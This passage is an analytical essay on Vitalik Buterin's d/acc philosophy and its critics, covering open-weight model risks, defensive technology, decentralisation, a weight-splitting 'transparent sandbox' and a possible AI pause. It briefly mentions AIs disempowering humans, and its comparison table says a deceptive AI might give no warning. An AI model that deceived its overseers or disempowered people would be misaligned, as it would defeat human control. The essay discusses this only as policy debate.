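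The serious danger is misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can recall the downloaded copies, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. Buterin's answer is to spread defences as well, so the order of events matters. A model that can find flaws in software is fairly safe to release after developers have used it to repair their programs, and one that can design a virus is much safer to release after buildings have clean air. Buterin's plan therefore assumes that defences arrive in time, much as Alexander's assumes that alignment does.

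The leading American labs are less hostile to open models than the debate might suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls these models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, and says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That is a reason for the United States to stay ahead whether or not anyone publishes weights. Buterin has similar fears about any government or company, including American ones.

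For people who distrust both open weights and a single lab, Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, the long list of numbers that defines it. Because nobody can run the model with only part of its weights, no company or government could secretly copy it or use it alone. But each holder could also block the others, as in Buterin's design for a soft pause, and the model would probably run more slowly because the sites would have to exchange data constantly. Governments would also need to agree to the arrangement before one of them had a decisive lead, since a country that could win alone would have little reason to share.

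The best evidence for Alexander's side came in the week after Buterin's essay, when American security agencies and eight large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz observed that some AI discoveries might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. With such a lead, the people who find a weakness can warn everyone before criminals find it with an open model. D/acc is also supposed to give defenders new capabilities first. But the leaders would have to choose to give the warning, and Buterin wants safeguards that would still work if they kept the discovery to themselves.

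## Is d/acc a position of its own or a refusal to take sides?

Buterin has criticised e/acc's faith in markets, OpenAI's old board, plans for a world authority over AI and, most recently, Scott Alexander. Yet very few people have publicly accused him of refusing to take sides. No leading figure in e/acc seems to have done so in writing, and hardly anyone has dismissed d/acc as a disguised call for a slowdown. He may have persuaded people, but it is also possible that agreeing with him required neither side to give up much, in which case the lack of complaints would count against him.

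*Technological Metamodernism*, serialized on Substack, contains the clearest version of the charge that d/acc refuses to take sides. It is an invented conversation between a "Reader" and a guide called Hilma. In the chapter on d/acc, written about two years after Buterin's essay, the Reader complains that d/acc claims the good parts of both acceleration and caution while "avoiding commitment to either".

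Hilma does not really answer this. She turns to the difficulty of telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, and worries that d/acc could become a "Rorschach test" in which people see whatever they already wanted to build. She had earlier defended d/acc as "both-and thinking" because it combines acceleration with caution. That defence is too weak, because nearly everybody in the dispute could say the same. Bayeslord did not object to work on making AI reliable, and Wiblin thinks effective altruists want almost every useful technology. If d/acc is a position of its own, that has to show in what its supporters would refuse to build or allow.

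One LessWrong reader asked for a one-paragraph summary of d/acc and called Buterin's essay a "seemingly random assortment" of one person's beliefs, though another thought a common banner was still worth trying for. The request was fair, and d/acc can be summarised in a sentence. It would speed up inventions that protect people and spread power, discourage those that favour attack, and avoid building superintelligent machines that act independently of humans. A few of Buterin's examples, such as polling software, fit this summary loosely, but most fit well.

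### Eight invitations

Near the end of *My techno-optimism*, in a passage headed "Is d/acc compatible with your existing philosophy?", Buterin addresses eight kinds of reader and tells each why they can support d/acc. This helps to explain the essay's warm welcome, because readers could find the entry written for them and ignore the other seven. It also explains the suspicion that d/acc is a refusal to take sides, because telling eight audiences that you share their views can seem unprincipled.

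Buterin asks more of each group than his entries first suggest. He wants e/acc readers to become much more selective. He tells effective altruists that d/acc rebrands their idea of differential technology development, but with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He asks the most of libertarians, who must be more critical of the "techno-capital machine" and accept government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

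Buterin asks much less of the other groups. He offers public health advocates a long-term vision and some common ground with "tech people". He offers lunarpunks, who put privacy first, d/acc's own emphasis on privacy. He says d/acc can "easily include" the concerns of pluralists, followers of the economist Glen Weyl who want better tools for democratic cooperation. He has no entry for people who want to stop AI development, although many of them would recognise themselves in the one for effective altruists.

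Whether the list is evasive depends on how one reads it. If a d/acc project must satisfy all eight groups, each added group rules out more projects, and d/acc becomes quite demanding. A cheap air filter would pass, but a faster guidance chip for missiles would fail, even though many accelerationists would like it. If a project needs to satisfy only one group, almost anything passes. Buterin's text supports the demanding reading, at least for e/acc readers, because he calls d/acc a more selective kind of e/acc. People who apply the label to whatever they were already building are relying on the lenient reading.

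### A rebranding of what?

Unchained criticised both camps in the week the essay appeared. The Unchained writer sees effective altruism and e/acc as branches of the same Silicon Valley ideology, and thinks the flaws in both lead to authoritarianism. On that view, declining to choose between them is itself a position against the ideology they share.

The writer found Buterin far more nuanced than either camp, but saw d/acc as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism common in the Ethereum community. Buterin partly agrees. In 2025 he described d/acc as extending cryptocurrency's underlying values, such as decentralisation and censorship resistance, to other technologies. But his worry about extinction and his wish for clean air in every building are closer to effective altruism than to Ethereum's politics.

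D/acc draws on at least two older ideas, differential development and libertarianism, and Buterin uses each to limit the other. Differential development alone would allow a world government to watch everyone in order to stop dangerous inventions, while libertarianism would let anybody publish anything, including instructions for making a plague. People who hold both views have to reject both policies, which is a real commitment even if neither idea is new.

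Unchained's writer also made the essay look more one-sided than it is by taking Buterin's call for an open-source movement to lead, ahead of "closed and proprietary corporations and venture capital funds", as a criticism of effective altruists who resist wide access to AI. But Buterin was discussing brain-computer interfaces at that point, and a remark about venture capital funds applies more naturally to Andreessen, who runs one.

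### Taking d/acc apart

Buterin offered his own defence in January 2025, when he removed each part of d/acc in turn and described the view that remains.

Buterin says that without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised e/acc. That approach may prevent dictatorship by the particular tribe someone fears, but it leaves attack easy and offers no good answer to AIs disempowering humans as a whole.

Without decentralisation and democracy, people might accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He also objects to milder forms of central control, including the secrecy that lets biotechnology developers avoid public scrutiny.

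The alternative to acceleration is trying to slow technological progress or shrink the economy. Buterin thinks delay would do too much harm and would fail unless a totalitarian government enforced it, because whoever found the best deniable way to cheat would get ahead. He concedes that holding back can work for a while. His examples are European food, which he considers healthier than American food, and the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

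This is a good reply to anyone who thinks d/acc is compatible with everything. Each of the views he rejects has real supporters, and he says what is wrong with it. But the last comparison doesn't address the opponents who matter most. Few people worried about AI want a smaller economy or slower progress in general; Mowshowitz, for example, essentially supported d/acc wherever AI was not involved. They want to delay only AI, and Buterin's case against slowing everything gives no reason not to. Later in the same essay, he considers how to pause AI himself.

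### Doubts about the two scales

The method also assumes that people can tell which technologies are defensive and which spread power. A LessWrong reader who replied in March 2025 found Buterin's thinking "impressively similar" to their own but doubted both distinctions. On group size, the reader argued that a big group can build everything a small group can, and more. A village, for example, can use solar panels but not make them. Buterin can answer that a household with solar panels doesn't need the factory's permission to use them.

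The reader's doubt about defence is harder to answer. They argued that it has always been easier to blow something up than to keep it in order, and that people have mostly protected territory by threatening to retaliate. *Technological Metamodernism* gives the good example of submarine-based nuclear missiles. Neither side in the Cold War could destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, so neither could expect to strike first and escape punishment. Buterin classes nuclear weapons as favouring offence, yet these missiles may have helped to prevent a nuclear war.

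Buterin wants to deter attackers by making their attacks fail. He says much less about deterrence through punishment, which armed forces have relied on for decades. Someone who thinks peace depends on retaliation would list different protective technologies, and we can't tell which list is right from the meaning of "defence".

The same reader wondered how d/acc would outlive its founder. As they saw it, d/acc depends on followers who build only approved technologies and praise others for doing the same. They doubted that culture alone would keep people doing this in 2200, and preferred to leave future generations with incentives. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable is one such incentive, but it covers only a small part of his programme.

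Another group, the d/acc Research Group, questions d/acc in order to improve it. It calls its project "critical d/acc" and starts from the premise that the ethical intuitions behind d/acc are "epistemically antifragile", so that criticizing its categories in public will strengthen its core insights. Open criticism is a good habit, but the group assumes in advance that d/acc will benefit from it. If the LessWrong reader is right about retaliation, examining the category of defence closely might weaken d/acc.

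### What each side would have to give up

By March 2026, a16z crypto was presenting e/acc and d/acc as "two competing visions" for AI, but many accelerationists still saw d/acc as a slower version of e/acc. The table compares Buterin's main commitments with the likely reactions of accelerationists such as Verdon and of people who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI.

| Buterin's commitment | Accelerationists | People who want a pause now |
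|---|---|---|
| Discourage technologies that favour attack | Object to anyone choosing collectively | Mostly agree |
| Build AI as a tool for people, not as an independent agent | Object to closing off other kinds of mind | Agree, but doubt that competition will allow it |
| Be able to cut industrial computing power by 90 to 99 per cent | Object | Want it used now, since a deceptive AI might give no warning |
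| Leave consumer hardware alone | Agree | Fear that dangerous AI will eventually run on it |
| Let no single company, government or world body control superintelligence | Agree | Some would accept a world body |
| Merge people with machines | Accept it as one future among several | Mostly think it would come too late or fail |

To adopt d/acc, each side would have to accept at least three things it dislikes, so d/acc is more than a refusal to take sides. Accelerationists mostly object to the principle that somebody should steer or restrain technology, while those who want a pause mostly object to Buterin's timing or doubt that his plans would work. This suggests that d/acc is closer to the pause position than to e/acc, despite its name.

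Buterin gives no rule for cases where defence and decentralisation conflict. For example, he praises Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, but one company owns Starlink and could switch it off. He admits that the leading projects in vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are proprietary, and wants better public funding for open ones. He doesn't say how much protection people should give up in the meantime to avoid depending on a few firms.

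Buterin is also vague about who would apply a rule against attack-favouring technology, and he distrusts both small boards and crowds in that role. *Technological Metamodernism* calls the democratic part of d/acc its "most significant unfinished business", because d/acc relies mostly on cryptography and distributed networks and leaves open how a large and divided population should choose.

The largest gap concerns superintelligence. After reporting his 2023 polls, Buterin asked whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing schemes. He suggested that a ban might exempt biomedical AI, and that governments might require whatever remained legal to be open source. This is close to what many advocates of a pause want, but he asked only about a ban's popularity and never said whether he would support one. In 2025 he was more specific, but he offered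 a soft pause only as a fallback.

### A principle for not joining

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin gives a moral reason for keeping his distance from camps. He quotes a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war", a long dispute over how many transactions the network should handle at once. The podcast describes a collision between two ideals, both with loyal believers, in which only one could survive. Buterin asks whether the average human conflict is like this. If it is, people who press their own idea of justice too hard can do as much damage as people who are merely selfish. So the trait Nielsen praises, Buterin's refusal to make any one goal supreme, is the same one the Reader complains about.

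The principle doesn't stop Buterin from taking sides. He tells people who expect another industrial revolution what they would naturally feel "if you believe this", and does the same for people who expect superintelligence soon. This resembles the eight invitations of 2023, but here he says both groups have reason to oppose the race between the leading labs, even though that puts him at odds with Alexander. In the last of the essay's six parts, he asks how he would approach AI safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and open models.

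Tolerance of this kind works best when rivals can each go their own way. Catholics and Protestants could eventually share a town, and Bitcoin's factions could run separate networks. Superintelligence is different because a single company's decision to build it could affect everyone, including people who voted to wait. Buterin's principle is a good reason to negotiate with the other side, but it doesn't settle what he should do if they build it anyway.
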